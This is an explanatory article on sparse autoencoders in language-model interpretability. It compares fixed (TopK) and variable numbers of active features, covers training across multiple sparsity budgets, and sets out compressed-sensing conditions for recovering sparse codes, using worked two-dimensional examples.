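# Fixed and variable numbers of active features in sparse autoencoders

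## How a sparse autoencoder represents an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these sums to look for concepts that the larger network has learned. Some autoencoder designs use the same number of vectors for every input, and others let the number vary. This choice affects which vectors the autoencoder uses for an input and, during training, which vectors it learns.

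### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examines small open models including Pythia-70M, whose activations each have 512 numbers.

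The individual numbers rarely have a clean meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most work on sparse autoencoders therefore starts from a different unit, the feature: a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that the network is assumed to represent as a direction in activation space. If $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present, the activation is

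$$x = a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + \dots$$

with $a_j = 0$ for every feature that is absent. Only this last step has to be linear. The rule by which the network decides whether a text is in Arabic script can be as complicated as it likes.

This picture has decent evidence behind it but remains a hypothesis. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in an image model, where the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball is close to the activation for a picture of both. The paper also lists cases that fit badly. An object's pose varies along a closed loop, which a single straight direction can capture only roughly. A plain sum also doesn't record which properties belong to which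 objects, so "blue triangle and red square" has the same four terms as "blue square and red triangle".

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

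When feature directions overlap, they interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. This interference is small when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces reduce it further because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings from toy networks generalise to real ones.

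If superposition does occur in language models, the list of directions that undoes it, called the dictionary, must have more directions than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many different weighted sums of directions give the same activation. Requiring that only a few terms be non-zero narrows the choice, and the theory of compressed sensing describes when this requirement is enough to determine the sum.

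### A short history

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 1993, when Mallat and Zhang wrote signals as sparse sums over an oversized dictionary, and to 1996, when Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary from the data. This method, known as sparse coding, alternates between two steps that Klindt and colleagues call sparse inference and dictionary learning. Sparse inference searches for each data point's coefficients while the dictionary is held fixed, and dictionary learning then adjusts the dictionary's directions while those coefficients are held fixed.

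The search takes a lot of computation because it has to run again for every data point. An autoencoder replaces it with a learned function that maps an activation to its coefficients in one pass. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) built such a network for small images of handwritten digits and toys. They made it sparse by keeping only the $k$ hidden units with the largest values. Others applied a k-sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2017 and sparse coding to the activations of the language model BERT in 2021.

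Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool for language models in 2023, with the work of Cunningham and colleagues and of Bricken and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic search methods. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle their 8 billion training examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features the model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder has roughly the same computing power as one of the model's own layers. Gao and colleagues later trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations.

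### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let the activation $x$ have $d$ numbers and let the autoencoder have $n$ hidden units, called latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Each latent is meant to correspond to one feature. The encoder works in two steps:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p).$$

Each latent has a detector, which is a row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. The row's inner product with the activation, shifted by the biases $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives the latent's pre-activation $p_j$. The function $\sigma$ then keeps some latents active and sets the rest to zero. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each input.

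The decoder adds the pieces back together:

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n.$$

The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the columns of the decoder matrix and form the dictionary. Designers commonly fix the length of each vector at one. Without a constraint like this, the autoencoder could double a vector's length and halve its coefficient. The sum would stay the same, but the smaller coefficient would understate the vector's contribution to it.

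Training adjusts all of these weights to lower the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over a large sample of activations. With TopK this is the whole of the main objective. Designs that leave the number of active latents open add a penalty on $z$; Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both used the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The true features $g_j$ appear nowhere in the loss, since nobody knows them. Any match between the learned directions and the network's features has to come about indirectly, as a by-product of rebuilding activations with few terms.

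Three quantities describe the result. The support is the set of latents with non-zero values on a given input. The active count, which the literature writes as L0, is the size of that set, and its mean over many inputs is the average active count. Variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

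where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect autoencoder scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, under the name normalised mean squared error, so that lower is better.

### An example in two dimensions

Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

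Suppose for now that these are also the directions of the network's true features, and set all biases to zero.

Input A is the activation $(1.8, 2.4)$. It equals $3 d_3$, so one direction is enough and the support is $\{3\}$. Input B is $(3, 2)$, which the network has built as $3 d_1 + 2 d_2$. None of the three directions points along $(3, 2)$, so one direction cannot reconstruct it exactly. The closest approximation with one direction is $3.4\, d_3$, which leaves a squared error of 1.44, about 11% of the squared length of 13. An autoencoder restricted to one direction would therefore reconstruct most of input B using $d_3$, the one feature that input B does not contain.

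An encoder can select the active features by using the dictionary directions as detectors. On input A, the pre-activations are 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. All three are positive although only feature 3 is present, which is an example of interference. If a ReLU passes all three, the decoder returns $(3.6, 4.8)$, exactly twice the activation. If the encoder keeps only the largest, the reconstruction is perfect.

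On input B the pre-activations are 3.0, 2.0 and 3.4. An encoder that keeps two latents picks $d_3$ and $d_1$ and leaves out $d_2$, which is the wrong pair. A budget of one, which suits input A, is too small for input B. A trained encoder could do better, because its weights are less constrained and it has biases. But the geometry of the directions gives $d_3$ a high pre-activation, and a good encoder has to learn to correct for this.

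### Three senses of "represent"

It is natural to ask whether the autoencoder represents input B well, and the question has at least three readings.

One question is whether the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Researchers can check this on any network, which is a large part of why papers report it so often. How good the reconstruction looks depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activation in GPT-4 with the output of their largest autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activation to zero.

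A representation can also be judged by its support, that is, by whether the active latents are the ones whose features are really in the activation. Input B shows that a representation can reconstruct an activation exactly and still have the wrong support. The sum $1.5\, d_1 + 2.5\, d_3$ equals $(3, 2)$ and uses no more directions than the true sum, but anyone reading the active latents would wrongly conclude that feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent.

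The last reading concerns the whole dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues aim for a dictionary in which every true feature $g_j$ should have a learned direction close to it. Suppose that a second autoencoder has learned $d_1$, $d_2$ and, in place of $d_3$, the direction $e = (0.83, 0.55)$, which points along input B. The sparsest exact sum for input B then has one term, and the sparsest exact sum for input A has two.

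| Input | Dictionary with $d_3$ (correct) | Dictionary with $e$ (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = (1.8, 2.4) | $3 d_3$ | $1.8 d_1 + 2.4 d_2$ |
| B = (3, 2) | $3 d_1 + 2 d_2$ | $3.61 e$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly with an average of 1.5 active latents, so no combination of error and sparsity can distinguish them on these inputs. More data can help if feature 3 often occurs alone, because the wrong dictionary needs two latents for each activation along $d_3$. But features that nearly always occur together produce few such activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that correlated or hierarchical features can support substantially different decompositions, so a low error does not show that the dictionary is unique. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely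 large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation and reconstruct everything with one active latent, yet reveal nothing about the network.

A correct dictionary also does not guarantee that the encoder will choose the right features. In the example, the simple encoder chose the wrong pair for input B even though the dictionary was entirely correct.

Of the three readings, only reconstruction can be measured directly in a real language model. Scoring a support or a dictionary requires knowing the true features, which researchers know only in synthetic data they generated themselves. For real models they rely on partial evidence, such as whether separate training runs find the same features. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic-script feature had a close counterpart in a second model trained from a different random start, with a correlation of 0.91, although they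 had picked that feature because it was easy to analyse. The title of a more recent study of seed dependence, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), suggests that individual features can differ between runs. Even agreement between runs would not show that the features are the true ones, since both runs could contain the same error.

### One budget for unequal inputs

Suppose one activation is a sum of 10 features and another is a sum of 50. Can a sparse autoencoder represent both well if it allows the same number of active latents for each?

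Suppose one activation is a sum of 10 features, another is a sum of 50, and each latent represents one feature. An autoencoder that uses 10 latents for every input omits at least 40 features of the larger sum. If it uses 50, 40 of them have no feature to represent in the smaller sum. Using 30 matches the average of the two, but is 20 too few for the larger sum and 20 too many for the smaller. Gao and colleagues, whose own design forces exactly $k$ latents on every token, call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain only the average. Newer designs such as *SoftSAE* (2026) let the number vary with the input.

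The harm from a fixed budget depends on whether "represent" refers to the support, the reconstruction or the dictionary. If the rule always keeps exactly $k$ latents, the support must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs, because one has 10 active features and the other has 50. The reconstruction may suffer much less, because the omitted features may be weak or a neighbouring direction may compensate for them, as $d_3$ did for input B. The effect on the dictionary depends on how training handles the missing and surplus latents over millions of examples, which we can't work out from the counts alone. The counts of 10 and 50 are also assumptions, because both the features and the number active are hidden in a real language model.

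## What a fixed number of active features does when inputs differ

TopK, the best-known rule for fixing the number of active latents, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each input. Gao and colleagues point out that this amounts to a threshold that varies from input to input. If the 32nd largest pre-activation is 0.9 on one input and 0.2 on another, a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ uses a threshold of about 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

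### Why Gao and colleagues adopted TopK

An existing alternative to Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder penalised hidden units that were active on too many training examples. Makhzani and Frey objected that this makes each unit activate rarely but doesn't guarantee that any particular input has a sparse representation. TopK guarantees a sparse representation for every input.

By 2024 the usual design for language models combined a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and Gao and colleagues had two complaints about it. One was shrinkage. Suppose a single latent is active, its direction is exactly right and the feature has strength $a$. The loss is

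$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and its minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, input A from the two-dimensional example gets a coefficient of 2.5 instead of 3, although the autoencoder has found the right feature. Raising $\lambda$ to get fewer active latents also shrinks the survivors further.

To measure this in trained autoencoders, Gao and colleagues fixed the set of active latents on each input and searched for the coefficients that best reconstructed the activation. In ReLU autoencoders, the search tended to raise the coefficients, as expected if the penalty had pushed them too low. In TopK autoencoders, it raised and lowered them about equally, and by smaller amounts.

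They also complained that the penalty makes the number of active latents hard to control. A researcher who wants 64 active latents has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial, but with TopK can just set $k = 64$. Setting $k$ directly also makes comparisons simpler. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between training runs to estimate how the penalty-based designs would perform at exactly 128 active latents.

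With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same number of active latents, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. It performed about as well as the Gated autoencoder, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is. Gao and colleagues also used an automatic tool to describe each latent by short patterns of tokens. The descriptions covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK autoencoders as in ReLU ones, and were at least 0.9 times as precise. They took this as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

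So the fixed count came along with a solution to other problems. Gao and colleagues put it first in their list of limitations.

### Shortfall and surplus

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) write in *AdaptiveK* that a uniform budget of active features gives simple inputs too much capacity and complex ones too little.

An input with more than $k$ features causes a shortfall. If the feature directions are orthogonal and the detectors match them, each pre-activation equals its feature's coefficient, so TopK drops the smallest features. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, which is the smallest error any choice of $k$ features could give. If the directions overlap, TopK may not choose the best $k$ features, because interference can raise an absent feature's pre-activation above that of a present one, as happened on input B.

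Gao and colleagues may have seen shortfalls in GPT-2 small. The two densest latents in their autoencoders track position in the text. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text, and the other is active on about 35% and grows stronger towards the beginning. They suspected that both would be active on more tokens if TopK didn't cut off their lower values. Tokens in the middle of a text still have a position, but TopK leaves out the latents that represent it.

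When an input has fewer than $k$ features, TopK has spare slots, and their effect depends on the remaining pre-activations. If the features are orthogonal, these pre-activations are all zero, so the spare slots add nothing. If the remaining pre-activations are negative, a ReLU after the TopK step sets them to zero, and the active count falls below $k$. If they are positive, they fill the spare slots, and the decoder adds directions for features that the input does not have.

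Input A's only feature is $d_3$, and its pre-activations are 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. With $k = 2$, the simple encoder keeps $d_3$ and $d_2$ and returns $(1.8, 4.8)$ instead of $(1.8, 2.4)$. The squared error rises from zero at $k = 1$ to 5.76, which is 64% of the activation's squared length.

In practice, spare slots nearly always fill. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU in their code, but it made no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive at reasonable budgets. Yao and colleagues examined six texts, from the simplest to the most complex in their test set. The TopK autoencoder used every slot at budgets from 20 to 320, and often left some empty at 640. Six texts are very few, but geometry gives a reason to expect this result. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about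 0.04 in magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If an activation contains a single feature and the dictionary has 32,768 random directions, about 16,000 absent features get a positive pre-activation. The largest of these is only around 0.15 times that of the real feature, but a ReLU keeps them all because they are positive.

A trained encoder does better than this calculation suggests, since it can use biases to push weak pre-activations below zero. The latents that fill spare slots also contribute to the reconstruction, so training adjusts them to do less harm, and they may even correct small errors left by the other latents. A latent in a spare slot can therefore lower the reconstruction error while still indicating a feature that is absent from the input.

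Another dense latent in GPT-2 small looks like a case of surplus. It has a clear meaning on the first token of a text, where its value is between about 14.6 and 14.8. But it is active on about 30% of all tokens, usually at much smaller values that Gao and colleagues couldn't interpret and took to be interference. The autoencoders always seemed to contain a second latent pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. They conjectured that the second latent cancels spurious activity in the first. If so, the two latents take up two slots on some tokens without representing anything.

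The marker that opens each text is an extreme case of an easy input because it never changes. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that one latent should ideally be enough for it. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ would give it 32, while the paper's design, which varies the number of latents per token, gives it 10.

### How much a shortfall costs

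The size of the shortfall error is easy to work out if the features are orthogonal. Let $S$ be the true count, which varies from input to input, and give every active feature a coefficient of 1. The squared length of the activation, or its energy, is then $S$. TopK keeps at most $k$ features and loses $\max(S - k, 0)$. The share of energy lost over many inputs is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(S - k,\, 0)]}{\mathbb{E}[S]}.$$

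Suppose that half the inputs have 10 features, half have 50, and $k = 30$. Inputs with 10 features lose nothing and those with 50 lose 20, so the average loss is 10 out of an average energy of 30, or a third, even though $k$ equals the average number of features.

Two equally common extremes are a harsh assumption. If a very large number of features each appeared rarely and independently, $S$ would approximately follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 30, its standard deviation would be about 5.5, so most inputs would have between 20 and 40 features. When the budget $k$ equals the mean, the expected shortfall of a Poisson count is $k$ times the probability that $S$ is exactly $k$, which here is $30 \times 0.0726 = 2.18$, a loss of about 7%. Real features don't occur independently (a text about chemistry contains many chemistry features at once), so $S$ could well vary more than this.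 For a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on the budget, the loss is about 0.4 times the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a mean of 30, a standard deviation of 10 would give a loss of about 13%.

The assumption that all features are equally strong matters even more. Suppose instead that the strongest feature on an input has a coefficient of 1, the next $1/2$, the next $1/3$, and so on, so the $j$-th feature has energy $1/j^2$. An input with 50 features then has a total energy of 1.625, and features 31 to 50 have a combined energy of only 0.013. If half the inputs have 10 features and half have 50, the average loss is about 0.4%.

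| True count $S$ | Size of the $j$-th feature | Energy lost at $k = 30$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or 50, equally often | 1 | 33% |
| Poisson, mean 30 | 1 | 7% |
| 10 or 50, equally often | $1/\sqrt{j}$ | 7% |
| 10 or 50, equally often | $1/j$ | 0.4% |
| Poisson, mean 30 | $1/j$ | 0.1% |

The added reconstruction error thus depends on how widely the counts are spread and how fast the coefficient sizes fall. When sizes fall quickly, inputs with very different counts differ less than their counts do. A standard measure of the effective number of active units divides the sum of the coefficients by the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector and squares the result. For 10 or 50 equal coefficients it gives 10 or 50, but when the $j$th coefficient is $1/j$ it gives about 5.5 or 12.5. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) builds this measure into a training penalty.

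A missed feature still counts as an error in the support, however small the feature is. A researcher who wants a good reconstruction may not care about features that hold less than 1% of the energy, but one who wants to know whether a particular weak feature is present might care a great deal.

The formula also leaves out the effect of surplus active features, because it treats features as orthogonal, and orthogonal features don't interfere. Under its assumptions, the best budget would be 50 active features, which loses nothing on any input. A larger budget than an input needs is harmful because features interfere.

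### How fast feature sizes fall in practice

Nobody can measure the sizes of the true features in a language model, but trained autoencoders give some hints. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders on an early layer of the language model Gemma-2 2B, with budgets of 64, 128 and 256. They ranked each autoencoder's latents by mean squared activation over 100,000 tokens. The values fell roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and dropped faster among the weakest latents. At these rates, the 100th latent's mean squared activation is about 1/115 to 1/350 of the first's.

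Those exponents describe the whole dictionary rather than a single input, so they can't simply be put into the arithmetic above, where they would give a loss between the last two rows for inputs with 10 or 50 features. A latent that is very strong on one token in a million has a tiny average activation. Peter and Søgaard also found that the frequency of activation falls nearly as fast, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. Most of the decline in average activation could therefore come from how often latents are active, and the latents active on any one input might still be similar in size.

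More useful evidence comes from the effect of $k$ on the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders as a function of $k$ and the number of latents $n$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the unexplained share of variance is about 0.42 at $k = 32$, 0.37 at $k = 64$ and 0.34 at $k = 128$. The first 32 latents explain 58% of the variance, and the next 32 add far less. If TopK were dropping many features as strong as the ones it kept, doubling $k$ should reduce the unexplained share far more.

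This suggests that having too few active features increases reconstruction error only slightly. However, the formula compares separately trained autoencoders and averages over all tokens, so the increase could still be large for a minority of inputs. It is also unclear how much of the remaining error consists of features. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations include components with little or no structure, which no reasonable number of active features would capture.

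Their results by position are some evidence that the number of features varies between tokens. Within contexts of only 64 tokens, later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and the authors hypothesised that later positions hold more features. If so, a fixed number of active features would reconstruct later tokens less well. But later positions might instead hold rarer features that the dictionary never learned, and allowing more active features would not help with those.

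### One dictionary for several budgets

One response to these problems is to train a dictionary that works at many values of $k$, which an ordinary TopK dictionary does not. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents that trained autoencoders kept at test time. Reconstruction error fell until the number was slightly past the training value of $k$, then rose substantially as more latents were kept. The language model's predictions degraded less. Gao and colleagues described this pattern as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

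Jacquier and colleagues point to a likely reason. A latent that isn't selected for an input doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss doesn't train its pre-activation on that input. Many latents just below the cutoff can have meaningless values, and allowing more active latents at test time includes them in the reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the losses for more than one budget. Their example is

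$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with $k$ latents. With $k = 32$, the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from its 32 strongest latents and again, at one-eighth of the weight, from its 128 strongest. This was enough to keep the error from rising at larger budgets. The price was a slightly higher error at $k$ itself than plain TopK achieved.

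Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, take the idea further. Their HierarchicalTopK averages the error over every budget up to a maximum $K$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. The strongest latent takes part in all $K$ reconstructions and the weakest in only one, so training favours putting the most useful latents first. The extra computation is small because each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more term. In their implementation, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, against 9.92 for a similarly optimised TopK.

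Balagansky and colleagues trained one such autoencoder with $K = 128$ on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, using a dictionary of 65,536 latents and a billion tokens of text. They also trained separate TopK autoencoders with 32, 64 and 128 active latents. The single dictionary matched or beat each of these at the budget that autoencoder was trained for. Computing the loss at every eighth budget worked as well as computing it at all 128, but using only every 64th made the results clearly worse at small budgets.

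The experiment also suggests why a dictionary trained with a large $k$ does badly at a small one. When the authors cut $k$ from 128 to 32 in a TopK autoencoder, many latents became active on fewer than one token in 100,000. These latents had apparently been taking the lower places in the ranking. HierarchicalTopK kept many more of its latents in use. On an automated test, its latents were also about as interpretable at 128 as at 32, whereas the separately trained TopK autoencoder was less interpretable at 128 than at 32. These results come from one language model, and the authors say that the automated scores should be checked against human judgements.

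*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) adds up the losses for budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on active latents, and applies this method to CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. The version that gives more weight to small budgets left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, against 1.1% for TopK with $k = 256$ and 17.2% with $k = 64$. But at test time it drops the TopK step and keeps every positive latent, which leaves about 17% of the latents active. Some of the advantage over $k = 256$ surely comes from using more latents, since 17% is roughly 700 even in the smaller of the two dictionaries the paper could have used at that setting.

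Besides changing the loss over budgets, there are other ways to make a dictionary less dependent on $k$. Jacquier and colleagues penalize the effective number of active units before TopK selection. On image networks, this made reconstruction less sensitive to the $k$ used at test time and slightly improved variance explained at the training budget, for instance from 0.776 to 0.800 for one network at $k = 32$. Letting the count vary during training has a similar effect. The mutual-choice design gave usable reconstructions over a wider range of $k$ than TopK did, without any extra loss term.

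A dictionary that works with many different numbers of active features still doesn't choose the number for each input. Training produces a ranking of features that is useful at any cutoff, so a separate rule can set the cutoff for each input.

The simplest such rule is a fixed threshold, which keeps every latent above a certain value and lets the count vary. In the equal-size example with 10 or 50 features, a threshold of 0.5 would keep exactly the right features on every input. It would keep 30 on average, the same number at which TopK loses a third of the energy. Trained autoencoders show no comparable gain. Gao and colleagues found that for Multi-TopK a fixed count and a fixed threshold gave nearly identical errors at the same average count. Balagansky and colleagues switched from a fixed count to a fixed threshold at an average of 64 latents. Variance explained fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511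 in their TopK autoencoder and barely changed in their HierarchicalTopK autoencoder.

Those dictionaries were trained with fixed counts, which may have led them to spread every activation over a similar number of latents. But Balagansky and colleagues also tested BatchTopK, which fixes only the average count during training, and the threshold raised its variance explained by just 0.0013. For reconstruction, at least, these results look much more like the bottom rows of the table than the top row.

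## When a sparse combination can be recovered

In the two-dimensional example, input B equals both $3d_1 + 2d_2$ and $1.5d_1 + 2.5d_3$, so even a perfect reconstruction does not determine its support. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when only one sparse combination can produce an input and when a practical algorithm can find it.

### The problem with a known dictionary

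Let the $n$ directions of a dictionary be the columns of a matrix $D$ with $d$ rows, where $n$ is larger than $d$, and let $a$ be the list of $n$ coefficients, most of them zero. The activation is

$$x = Da.$$

In compressed sensing, $x$ and $D$ are known and the task is to find $a$. Usually, $a$ is a long signal and $x$ is a short list of measurements of it. Here, $x$ is the activation instead.

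The obvious solution to look for, among the infinitely many, is the one with the fewest non-zero coefficients. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that finding this solution is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work for every dictionary. Trying every set of directions is infeasible because there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 10 directions out of 16,384.

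### Uniqueness and the spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In the two-dimensional example, no two directions are parallel, but $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2 - d_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3.

If an activation is a sum of fewer than half the spark, that sum is its only sparsest representation. The proof is short. Suppose that two different coefficient lists $a$ and $a'$ give the same activation. Then $D(a - a') = 0$, so the non-zero entries of $a - a'$ pick out a dependent set of directions, and there must be at least $\text{spark}(D)$ of them. But $a - a'$ cannot have more non-zero entries than $a$ and $a'$ have between them. Writing $\lVert a \rVert_0$ for the number of non-zero entries,

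$$\lVert a \rVert_0 + \lVert a' \rVert_0 \ge \text{spark}(D).$$

If $a$ has fewer than half the spark, $a'$ must have more than half.

In the example, half the spark is 1.5. Input A uses only one direction, so its sparsest representation is unique. Input B uses two, so the theorem does not guarantee uniqueness, and a different combination of two directions also produces it.

The spark can be at most $d + 1$, because any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent. A dictionary whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers reaches this maximum with probability one. In 2,304 dimensions, every sum of up to 1,152 directions would then be the sparsest that gives the same activation. This result has limited practical use because it assumes error-free activations and an exhaustive search, and because calculating the spark of a given dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest sum.

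### Mutual coherence

Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. For directions of length one it is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

A low coherence means that a few directions can't cancel each other. Take any non-zero $v$ with $Dv = 0$. The inner product with $d_i$ gives $v_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, v_j$. If $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, it follows that

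$$|v_i| \le \mu\,(\lVert v \rVert_1 - |v_i|), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |v_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1 + \mu}\, \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

No entry can hold more than a share $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total, so $v$ must have at least $1 + 1/\mu$ non-zero entries. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and a sum of $k$ directions is the unique sparsest one if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

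Donoho and Elad (2003) obtained this bound in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. Earlier work dealt with dictionaries made of two bases.

The same condition guarantees that two fast algorithms succeed. Basis pursuit solves a linear programme to find the exact solution with the smallest $\lVert a \rVert_1$. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the sum step by step, adding the direction that best matches the part not yet explained.

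Let $a_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of $d_1$ with the activation is at least $|a_1|(1 - (k-1)\mu)$ in size, and that of an absent direction is at most $|a_1| k \mu$. OMP therefore picks a true feature first if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the bound above. It then refits the coefficients, subtracts the result from the activation and repeats. At each step, this argument guarantees only that the strongest remaining feature outranks every absent one. It doesn't show that all $k$ true features would do so at once, which a TopK encoder needs because it chooses them in a single pass.

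### The null space and restricted isometry properties

Coherence looks at directions two at a time. Two stronger tools look at whole sets.

A dictionary has the null space property of order $k$ if, for every non-zero $v$ with $Dv = 0$ and every set $S$ of $k$ positions,

$$\sum_{j \in S} |v_j| < \sum_{j \notin S} |v_j|.$$

Basis pursuit recovers every sum of up to $k$ directions if and only if this condition holds. Any other solution has the form $a + v$, where $a$ is the true one. If $S$ is the support of $a$, adding $v$ lowers the sum of absolute values on $S$ by at most the left-hand side and raises the sum outside $S$ by the right-hand side. The coherence bound is a special case because any $k$ entries of $v$ hold at most a share $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ of its total absolute value, which is below one half whenever $k < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$.

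In the two-dimensional example, every such $v$ is a multiple of $(0.6, 0.8, -1)$. Each entry's absolute value is less than the sum of the other two, so the property holds for $k = 1$. It fails for $k = 2$ because $0.6 + 0.8$ is more than 1. For example, the true coefficients for input B add up to 5 and those of the wrong pair add up to 4, so basis pursuit returns the wrong pair.

The restricted isometry property requires a dictionary to roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors. Its constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

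$$(1 - \delta_k)\lVert v \rVert_2^2 \le \lVert Dv \rVert_2^2 \le (1 + \delta_k)\lVert v \rVert_2^2$$

holds for every $v$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, no $2k$ directions are dependent, and any sum of $k$ directions is unique. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a stronger result by Candès. If $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$, minimising the sum of absolute values recovers every such sum, and noise causes only a proportionate error.

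Restricted isometry is sufficient for sparse recovery but not necessary. In *Improved bounds for sparse recovery from subsampled random convolutions*, Mendelson, Rauhut and Ward (2016) proved their results using a weaker condition, a noise-tolerant version of the null space property.

### Random dictionaries

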